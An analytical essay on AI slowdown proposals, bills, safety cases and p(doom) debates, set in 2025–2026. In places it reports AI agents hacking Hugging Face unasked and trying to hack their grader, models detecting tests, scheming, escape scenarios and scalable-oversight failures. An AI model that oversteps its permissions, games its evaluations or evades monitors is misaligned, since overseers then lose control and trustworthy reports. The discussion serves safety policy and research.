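In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to. About a week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see a "real risk" that AI research done by AI will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary.

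The letter asks the government to secure what Sunstein would call an option, the ability to slow AI development later if necessary. It doesn't ask for a restriction now, so it makes neither argument for one, and people who disagree about the danger could sign it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had argued against a ban on superintelligence in the debate with Tegmark, was working at OpenAI when he signed. He said that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

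Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. The comparison works because even the lowest estimate, 2%, is far too high a risk for a bridge, so it does not show what to do when some experts put the risk close to zero.

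In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws asked the companies to negotiate a slowdown among themselves (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators wanted the slowdown to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. Companies would therefore have to show only that safety research was moving faster than the rest of the field, which could be true for a year and still leave a large risk.

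Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger now that there were models worth studying.

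In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. The risk from most technologies also depends on what people do. A bridge's risk of collapse depends on its maintenance, but an engineer can still calculate a maximum load for a bridge in good repair. Someone could similarly ask Amodei for a bound on the risk from AI, assuming developers and governments take every precaution he recommends.

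He continues to oppose stopping or pausing AI development. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". On this rule the company continues until it is convinced of the danger. His proposals for legislation are stricter. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a leading model or use it internally, as well as before release.
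- The government or licensed testers would examine models, and the authorities could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety standards for that level.

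The power to enforce standards is the closest of these to the missing-bound argument, because the authorities could act when safeguards are missing, without proving danger. But a developer would only have to meet the standard, so the rule would be only as good as the standard. The waiting period requires no evidence of safety and ends automatically unless the regulator intervenes.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this voluntarily. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed most of the proposals but found no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or that it would notice if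 it couldn't, and asked for "a much better safety case".

### The bills in Congress

Most of the bills in Congress would make the government show danger before it could stop a company. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that under a draft bill Anthropic circulated, only a federal judge could block a model, and only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. If nobody could tell how dangerous a model was, the company would be free to release it.

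The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require federal testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model on request. This would produce evidence but would not settle how good the test results must be. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers, but the regulator's standard for approval would determine how heavy that burden is. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

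Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar says that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". The missing-bound argument cannot support a permanent ban, because it justifies a restriction only until somebody supplies the bound. Sanders and Casar need a further reason, such as a belief that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence, or that people should not build it even if they could control it.

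| Proposal | Reason for restriction | Who must show what | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Missing bound | Companies and experts must agree on safety protocols | Six months or more |
| Miotti | Missing bound | Developers must show that extinction risk is acceptable | Evidence of safety, below a limit on computing power |
| Wasil and colleagues | Missing bound | Developers must show that each risk is below its threshold | Evidence of safety |
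| Statement on Superintelligence | Missing bound | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Neither | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Partly a missing bound | Developers must meet standards, or regulators must find an unacceptable risk | Meeting the standards, or the end of the wait |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Demonstrated danger | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | The end of that risk |
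| MONITOR Act | Missing bound, if approval requires evidence of safety | Developers must satisfy a regulator | Approval |
| Sanders and Casar | Uncontrollable AI | Nobody | Nothing |

### Could anyone calculate a bound for AI?

A rule that requires a safety bound is a ban in practice unless somebody can supply one. Physicists managed it for colliders, at least for most of the disasters people had proposed, because they had several advantages:

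- Nature had already performed similar experiments an enormous number of times.
- They had a well-tested theory of most of what would happen.
- Where they were unsure, they usually knew which assumption was the more dangerous.
- Nuclei and stars behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them.

Nature has never produced a superintelligence, so there is no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record. The nearest substitute is a model's own history. If a model has completed a billion tasks without causing a catastrophe, the rule used for colliders lets us be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 3 in a billion per task. But if the chance were 3 in a billion, another billion tasks would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe (1 − e⁻³). The record therefore puts almost no limit on the risk from another billion tasks.

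If a developer tests a model *N* times without a catastrophe and customers then use it *n* times, the ceiling on the total risk is about 3*n*/*N*. Keeping it below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests for every use. Natural collisions like those in the LHC had far exceeded that ratio, but no company could run enough tests to match it for a popular AI model. The tests would also have to resemble real use. Good behavior in a sealed laboratory doesn't establish what a model would do with a real chance to escape, and giving it that chance is the experiment people are worried about. The company would also have to start testing from zero each time it trained a more capable model.

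A trusted theory can replace a long safety record. American regulators require designers of nuclear reactors to show that the core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years, though no reactor has run for nearly that long. Engineers know how pumps and valves fail and how often, so they can calculate a rate for the whole plant. AI developers cannot do this, because they train a model instead of assembling it from parts they understand. Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that research on what happens inside neural networks had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Mathematicians could prove some things about a model's behaviour, such as that a small change to the input would not alter the output, but few such proofs existed for leading models. Better tools could provide stronger evidence of both kinds.

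For some uncertainties about AI, it is clear which assumption is cautious. A tester who does not know a model's goals can assume that it is trying as hard as it can to cause a catastrophe. If the model would still fail, its real goals do not matter. LA-602 took the same approach when it assumed that every pair of nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. But other uncertainties about AI have no clearly cautious assumption. Training a model not to deceive people may make it honest or may teach it to deceive them more skilfully, so a developer who does not know which will happen cannot simply assume that more training is good or bad.

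AI developers lack the last advantage altogether. A nitrogen nucleus cannot recognise an experiment, but Wasil and colleagues cited evidence in 2024 that AI models could sometimes detect when people were testing them. During the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, the agents tried to hack the program that was grading their performance. They may have done this only to raise their scores, but a developer who relies on test results has to worry about any cheating. A Google DeepMind employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

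### Safety cases

Companies in several British industries already have to argue in writing that what they operate is acceptably safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted this practice to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They define a safety case as an argument that a set of AI systems has less than some small probability of causing a catastrophe when used in a particular setting. They give 0.1% as an example threshold, but they count thousands of deaths as a catastrophe and recommend stricter limits for worse ones.

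The developer first describes the systems and their setting, then lists the outcomes to prevent, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers. In the rest of the case, the developer argues that none of these will happen, whether one system acts alone or several act together. As with LA-602, the argument does not cover a disaster its writers left off the list. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also commission a "risk case" from people who argue that the systems are dangerous, as in a trial.

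They describe four kinds of argument, and expect developers to move from one to the next as AI becomes more powerful:

- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but safeguards such as monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** people can no longer judge for themselves, but AI advisers at least as credible as human experts say that it is safe.

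The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe is the easiest to turn into a bound on the risk. Suppose the feared outcome is that a model escapes onto the internet and keeps itself running. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, works out how this could happen and concludes that every route involves breaking into a server. The team then trains the model on examples of people succeeding at an easier version of that task and tests it. If the model still fails, it almost certainly cannot break into a real server. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model's goals, and it holds even if somebody steals the model and removes every safeguard.

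Researchers at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning to leading models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They wanted to rule out severe harm from scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. They argued that a successful schemer must be able to evade oversight and understand its own situation, and they tested these abilities with 16 tasks. No model reached a worrying level, so the researchers could argue that these models were almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming.

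The inability argument depends on the model failing the tests. A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer argue that inability limits the risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no one could claim that the best models were unable to hack a company. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over computers across the whole internet. An inability argument can also stop being valid between tests, because users give a model new tools or find better ways to use it.

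Even while the model keeps failing, the bound on the risk depends on how well the red team has searched for routes to catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the team overlooked a workable one, the bound is about 1% by Ord and colleagues' formula, a thousand times the threshold Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control. A developer could argue for a lower figure by showing that the model would be unlikely to take such a route, but would then be relying on how the model behaves as well as on what it cannot do.

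In control arguments, developers remain conservative about the model's intentions by assuming that it will use its best strategy against the safeguards, but that strategy is hard to find. A red team can stand in for a model that is less capable than its members, but not for one that can think of attacks they can't. Trustworthiness arguments must account for what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, inputs so rare that testers never try them but common enough to turn up among millions of users. Developers must also rule out that the model behaves well only while it waits for a better opportunity, which Clymer and colleagues thought would probably take fundamental advances in research. Deference arguments work only if developers have already shown that the advisers are trustworthy.

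Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on whether developers could use them soon, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None received the top rating on all three criteria. The highest-rated arguments included monitoring and relying on models to write out their reasoning where people can read it.

Companies have since published arguments of this sort about their own models. In its pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic stated this conclusion in words and gave no numerical upper limit that could be compared with a threshold. The conclusion also covers only that model and would not apply to a superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier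 Essay*, finds such reports useful and often embarrassing for the companies that publish them, but he worries that a company could easily satisfy a legal requirement for them without being candid.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed that companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends with people losing control of it. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who supposedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of catastrophe from the first atomic bomb. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant is above 90%.

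The calculation concerns one popular plan for controlling superintelligence. People cannot supervise a much more intelligent system directly, so they would use a trusted AI to supervise a slightly stronger one. Once they trusted that one, they would use it to supervise the next, and so on. If each of ten steps had an 80% chance of success, the chain would succeed only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it would succeed 60% of the time. Smaller steps are easier, but the chain needs more of them, so the MIT researchers calculated the best compromise between the size and number of steps.

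The researchers had language models play four games to find out how supervision might work in practice. In one, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another looked for it. From the results they estimated how the supervisor's chances change as the gap in ability grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, which come from a chess rating system where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points in every eleven games. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, the plan succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game but only 9–14% of the time in the others. Larger gaps gave worse results. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that control failed 92% of the time in "our most optimistic scenario", which is close to the worst of these four results.

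Using such a figure as the probability of losing control of a real superintelligence requires several assumptions:

- Supervising a superintelligence is like one of these games.
- The trends continue far beyond the models the researchers tested.
- The stronger AI is always trying to beat its supervisor.
- Developers have no better method, and no other safeguard would prevent a disaster after supervision failed.

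Some of these assumptions exaggerate the danger, since a model that shared its developers' goals would not be trying to win. Others could understate it, because a superintelligence might have strategies that do not exist in a simple game. The 90% estimate is therefore very uncertain, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

The study better supports the missing-bound argument. A company that planned to control superintelligence with this kind of supervision would have to show that it works, but the best published attempt to calculate its reliability found that it often fails. Tegmark invited anyone with a better plan to publish it so that others could look for flaws.

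### Ball's objection and Tegmark's reply

Ball and Tegmark debated the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025, on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira and rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution. Ball argued that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and would probably ban useful things under any definition. He imagined a future model that solves the major open problems in mathematics, speeds up several sciences and codes better than any living person. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

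Tegmark replied that the law does not need to mention superintelligence. It could list harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that the risk of each is small enough. Experts with no financial interest would judge the evidence. He would sort AI systems into classes, as regulators do with drugs, with few requirements for translation software and many for the most powerful systems.

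Ball answered that "you can't prove a negative". Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than for proof that the plane will never crash. Ball's objection doesn't apply to asking for a bound on risk, because a bound allows some risk. Tegmark pointed out that the rule for nuclear reactors already works this way.

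Ball's objection is stronger as a point about knowledge, because nobody knows which facts would show that a general-purpose AI is safe. Regulators do know which facts about a turbine blade matter, because engineers have studied many blades, including broken ones. In Ball's view, good standards come from experience with a technology, and rules written too early are burdensome and unrealistic. He said that if researchers could specify a test that would reassure them, he would support it, and that companies would probably run it without a law.

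Tegmark agreed that societies had usually learned from accidents, as they did with fire and cars, but argued that this fails when even one accident would be too many, as with hydrogen bombs, which nobody proposes to sell first and regulate later. Ball partly agreed, saying that lawsuits are a poor remedy for extreme disasters because even bankrupting an AI company would not cover the damage from a pandemic. But he had not seen a convincing account of how AI would cause human extinction, and thought that anyone proposing a new system of advance approval should have to make the case for it.

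Tegmark used thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, to show that a regulator need not understand a danger in advance. He said that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved it for morning sickness. The real history supports his point better than his version does, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not know that the drug caused birth defects when she refused to approve it. She refused because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate.

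Ball also thought that advance approval would do lasting harm. The FDA's trials measure average effects in large groups, which works for diseases that are much the same in everyone. Scientists now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's, but the old system persists because many people depend on it. AI changes faster than medicine, so mistakes in an early law could be worse. Industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to protect themselves, for instance by blocking a harmless model because it might replace workers. Tegmark conceded that approval could become political, and suggested starting with one light requirement, a quantitative argument that a system would not overthrow the government.

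Ball put his p(doom) at about 0.01% when asked, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put his at over 90% if AI remained unregulated. Shapira concluded that this gap explained almost all of their disagreement. The gap does explain much of it, but 0.01% is still ten times the threshold that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control, so even Ball's estimate would fail their test. He opposes the ban partly because he expects restrictions to do great harm by holding back technology and giving power to whoever controls the approvals.

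One of those dangers, a monopoly on a very powerful technology, follows from the need for evidence. Ball argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do so, which would give it a monopoly. Miotti, who proposed a single international institute, accepts this. A less drastic option is to study existing models, which Amodei considers a rich source of insight, but researchers would then have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones.

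Tegmark did not think anyone could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and he was willing to wait 20 years for one. At present death rates, about 1.2 billion people would die in that time. He expected the loss from waiting to be much smaller than that, because companies could keep building AI tools that people can control, including tools for curing diseases. Ball's imaginary mathematician is a hard case for this plan. If regulators classed it as a tool, people might still get most of the benefits under the ban, but if its makers could not show that it was controllable, it would be banned too.

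## Pessimists and moderates after "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", 2025–2026

Ball and Tegmark disagreed about whether AI is at all likely to cause a disaster. People who agree that it might kill everyone also disagree, about whether someone who puts the risk at 10% should want the same policy as someone who puts it at 90%. That second dispute came into the open in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

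Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Companies train an AI by rewarding behaviour they like, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this does not settle what the AI ends up wanting. The book's online supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which would get the barn painted. Nobody would notice the difference until the AI was intelligent enough to get what it wanted in other ways. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many children, but their descendants invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence with strange goals would have no particular reason to keep people alive, and that people would be unable to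 stop it.

Scott Alexander summarises the policy proposed in the book in *Book Review* (2025). The leading countries would sign a treaty banning further progress in AI. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, people without a licence could own only a few chips (perhaps fewer than ten), and governments would outlaw research that makes training cheaper. If a rogue state built an illegal data centre, the signatories would bomb it if they had to, even under threat of nuclear war. The ban would last for decades but not forever. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the book's supplement, says that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI.

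Neither author gives a probability. Alexander guesses that MIRI's is around 95–99%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Harms adds that Yudkowsky does not endorse any figure, partly because his estimates have been so unstable. If the ban made sense only to people who were that sure, it would have very few supporters.

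### How sure a supporter of the ban has to be

Soares had addressed this a few months earlier, in the discussion under his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He complained that people who worry about AI get lost in "turf wars" over whether it has a 90% chance of killing everyone or "only" about 25%. They forget their more important agreement that the race to superintelligence is reckless and the world would be far better off if it stopped. An elected official who asks one of them for advice then hears a lot of uncertainty and misses the agreement. By this reasoning, someone who puts the chance at 25% can support stopping without first being persuaded that it is 90%.

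But Soares does not extend this to very low probabilities. He thinks it does real damage to tell people that AI deserves attention "even if" the chance of disaster is tiny. One of his readers explained that people hear such appeals constantly and have learned to ignore them.

His colleague Rob Bensinger had made a fuller version of the argument in 2023. Bensinger observed that most AI researchers who do nothing about the danger are not confident that all will be well; they see some reasons for worry and some for hope, and end up moderately worried. He cited a 2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences, in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A critic pointed out that only about 17% of the researchers approached had replied, and doubted that a survey answer reflects a settled belief. Bensinger did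 not see why a moderately worried person should need to resolve every doubt, such as whether AI might stall near the human level, before deciding to pause.

He blamed this partly on two meanings of the word "conservative", which Yudkowsky had distinguished in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes the bridge will carry less traffic than expected, while a cautious engineer assumes it will carry far more. Researchers who predict modest effects from AI are being conservative like the accountant, when they should be conservative like the engineer. Yet Bensinger, like Soares, set a lower limit on how likely the danger must be. He wrote that it would not deserve major attention if it were very unlikely, because the world faces plenty of other threats.

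Soares and Bensinger therefore don't require catastrophe to be nearly certain, but they do require more than the lack of a proven upper limit on the risk. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 but admits they can't prove it is that low, the argument that no one has proven a limit applies to them. Soares's and Bensinger's arguments do not, because they are addressed to people whose own estimates are already alarming.

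On timing, Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on what nobody can rule out. The heads of AI companies say that AI could outperform human researchers within one to four years. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares writes that he and Yudkowsky hope this is wrong, but that neither they nor policymakers know that it is. He also reprints an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan is sceptical that AI will lead to extinction, but he concedes that this may be a failure of imagination and recommends prudent steps against the worst case. He calls the book's proposals worth serious consideration, which falls well short of supporting a ban.

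Another reviewer, whose piece is also called *Book Review*, is less confident than the authors but thinks their claim is probably true, and amends the title to "everyone (probably) dies". The high-probability argument for restricting AI still works for a reader like that, but it is harder to apply to readers who think catastrophe is unlikely.

### Bensinger's 10% and MacAskill's reply

One such reader was the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement. In a short review, he said the proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted from more practical work.

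Bensinger replied that MacAskill's alternative seemed to depend on several things going right. AI would have to improve gradually enough for researchers to learn to control it in time. Careful companies would have to avoid serious mistakes, and careless ones would have to behave well or be held back by their rivals. Whoever ended up with superintelligence would have to use it wisely. Bensinger thought it was hard to be more than 90% confident that all of this would happen, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that you would not let your family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that if it were the last plane out of a war zone, you would be desperate to find another way.

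He had some evidence that gradual progress is far from certain. Paul Christiano did more than anyone to popularise the idea that progress would be gradual, yet in 2018 he gave a sudden leap a 30% chance. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost.

Even so, a 10% chance that a plan's assumptions are wrong is not a 10% chance of ruin, because people might notice the problem and recover. If half of such failures ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 5%. That is still an absurdly high risk for a plane, so the correction makes little difference to anyone who accepts the comparison to flying.

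MacAskill's main answer was that Bensinger had misread him. He favours government monitoring of computing power and wants the ability to slow AI development later. He also expects AI to speed up its own development enormously, and called the current situation crazy. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and considers any estimate from 1% to 40% compatible with his overall view. Bensinger added a correction to his post. But MacAskill did not accept that a 10% risk implies the book's policy. He wrote that someone could consistently believe both that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium could reduce it, but that he did not know anyone who did.

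He thinks people who see a risk of that size should do many things at once, since each would help a little and some are easy. He worries that a campaign for a total ban makes people neglect the easy measures, or accept control of AI so centralised that a human dictator could seize it. Others may conclude that a ban is hopeless and give up. He described a conversation with someone who took the danger seriously and was rich enough to double all charitable spending on AI safety. This person had come to think that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered stupid, and would not discuss funding AI safety.

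MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that present safety work will be insufficient. One reader replied by asking how anyone could be so confident that it will be *sufficient*, and said that the easy measures would not bring the risk anywhere near "a comfortable 0.1%". This reply puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue development. It does not answer MacAskill's practical point, though, because a ban that is never enacted would not bring the risk down to 0.1% either.

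### A critic at 2.6%

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog went lower still. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, with perhaps another 8% for other ways in which AI could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. He reached the 2.6% by listing five ways that humanity might escape:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
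- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- If it does not, better alignment methods do (70%).
- If those fail too, an AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
- Even a hostile superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The blogger calls a risk of that size insane, thinks you are much more likely to die this way than in a car accident, and says the world should do far more to prevent it.

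Harms praised him for saying so, and did not ask him to become as pessimistic as people at MIRI. He explained that their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any, and that a newcomer who felt the same after one short book would be making a mistake. Harms separates the claim in the title from the book's advice to stop until there are better methods. Someone can accept the advice while being much less sure of the claim. But he thought that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed.

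He also objected to the method, because breaking a prediction into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. A similar calculation can make disaster look likely. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century sounds safe, but it implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

His most useful criticism is that the 2.6% already takes restrictions on AI into account. The blogger's first item includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, and the fourth assumes that governments would shut down dangerous systems and ban them. Without those two items, the remaining figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%. So the estimate is low partly because the blogger expects people to restrict AI, and nobody can use that part of it to argue that restriction is unnecessary. Many other p(doom) estimates probably have the same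 problem, since people seldom say how much restriction they are assuming.

### Yudkowsky's alternative to p(doom)

Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of asking for p(doom). In 2008 he objected to invented probabilities in the argument about the LHC, and he says that forcing his intuitions about AI into numbers would distort his thinking. He suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

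This has some advantages. Two people who both say 20% may mean different outcomes, assume different policies and agree about nothing. If both would license large data centres, they have found something they can do together. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's question, one person recalled arguing fruitlessly with someone about the value of free speech, then quickly agreeing once they talked about specific rules for social media.

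But the question assumes that a policy either prevents extinction or doesn't. Every real policy leaves some risk, and several measures may be worth having even if none would be enough alone. To answer the question, you have to decide how much remaining risk counts as prevention. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could name very different policies if one would be satisfied with 10% and the other insists on one in a million. Other AI safety researchers therefore defended asking for probabilities, provided that people state which outcome they mean and what they assume about everyone's precautions. One said that he constantly compares the risk in a world with careful companies and years to spare with the risk in a world without them, to see where his work would help most.

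### Why moderates want something else

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, comes closest to accepting the missing-bound argument while rejecting the book's policy. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he expects the world to have changed before anyone builds it. Researchers will probably have spent years working with powerful AI, and will have seen it do harmful things that nobody intended. Shlegeris thinks these changes will provide many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that the book should have defended Yudkowsky and Soares's view that they won't matter much.

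He said he would have been "entirely on board" with a book that made weaker claims: that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that society should require AI developers to keep the probability of extinction extremely low, and that developers are not on course to justify confidence in their systems. This is almost the missing-bound argument. But he considers relatively small, incremental measures much more promising than a ban.

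Shlegeris also defended MacAskill's review in an exchange with Bensinger. After hearing Shlegeris describe MacAskill's views, Bensinger said that MacAskill seemed to agree with most of what MIRI cares about: that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that the companies are behaving irresponsibly and that governments should get heavily involved. He said these points were "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or something worse. Shlegeris answered that the authors had chosen to build the book around near-certainty, so reviewers were entitled to criticise that.

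Alexander puts his own p(doom) below 25%, down from 33% in 2023. He finds it hard to get the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5–10%. If he shared the book's assumptions, he would consider its proposed treaty proportionate. But he describes moderates like himself as uncertain and looking for the least bad small steps. They want AI companies to be honest and transparent, the more responsible ones to stay in the race, and more research into how AI forms its goals. They hope to decide on bigger measures when the danger is closer and easier to understand. He says MIRI considers this approach as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

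Alexander also explains why a 5–10% chance of disaster does not usually make people change everything. Some people warn that sperm counts are falling towards zero, that insects are dying out and will take the food supply with them, or that births will collapse. A non-expert can rarely be more than 90% sure that any one of these warnings is wrong, but a society that took emergency action on each would do enormous damage. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and the feared disaster never came. But the same habit of waiting left Western countries unprepared for COVID in early 2020, when the virus was obviously going to spread. Alexander has no formula for telling the cases apart. He thinks AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, and that acting beforehand is especially important because a superintelligence could outwit any later response.

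Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk, Clara Collier traces its argument to writings from 2005 to 2008 and complains that a lot has happened since. She first said the argument depended on "FOOM", a runaway process in which an AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent. She withdrew that after criticism, but she still thinks the book's story needs a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Without such a break, researchers can learn from each generation before they build the next, and a slowdown near the end would be more useful than a halt today. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger said the book's disaster story involves gradual progress. He also said that a gradual approach would improve the odds only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a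 2,000-foot one.

A review in Lawfare judges the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, written by a critic who agrees with about half of the book, also finds that the book proves a fair bit less than it states. These are good objections to the claim that everyone will die, but they don't help a developer who has to show that the risk is small, because the developer would need favourable answers to the same questions.

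### Discounting the argument for doom

Readers who find the book persuasive but suspect that it contains a mistake can use the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to collider safety. Let *X* be a catastrophe following the creation of superintelligence by present methods, and *A* the statement that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that catastrophe is 98% likely if the argument is sound and 10% likely if it is not. A reader who is 70% confident in the argument should then put the risk at

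P(*X*) = 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 72%.

For a reader who is only 30% confident, it is

P(*X*) = 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 36%.

Neither reader is close to certain of catastrophe, and the second does not think it likely. With these inputs, a reader needs to be at least 45% confident in the book's argument before the risk passes 50%. Reasonable doubts about the book can therefore defeat the case for restriction that depends on catastrophe being likely.

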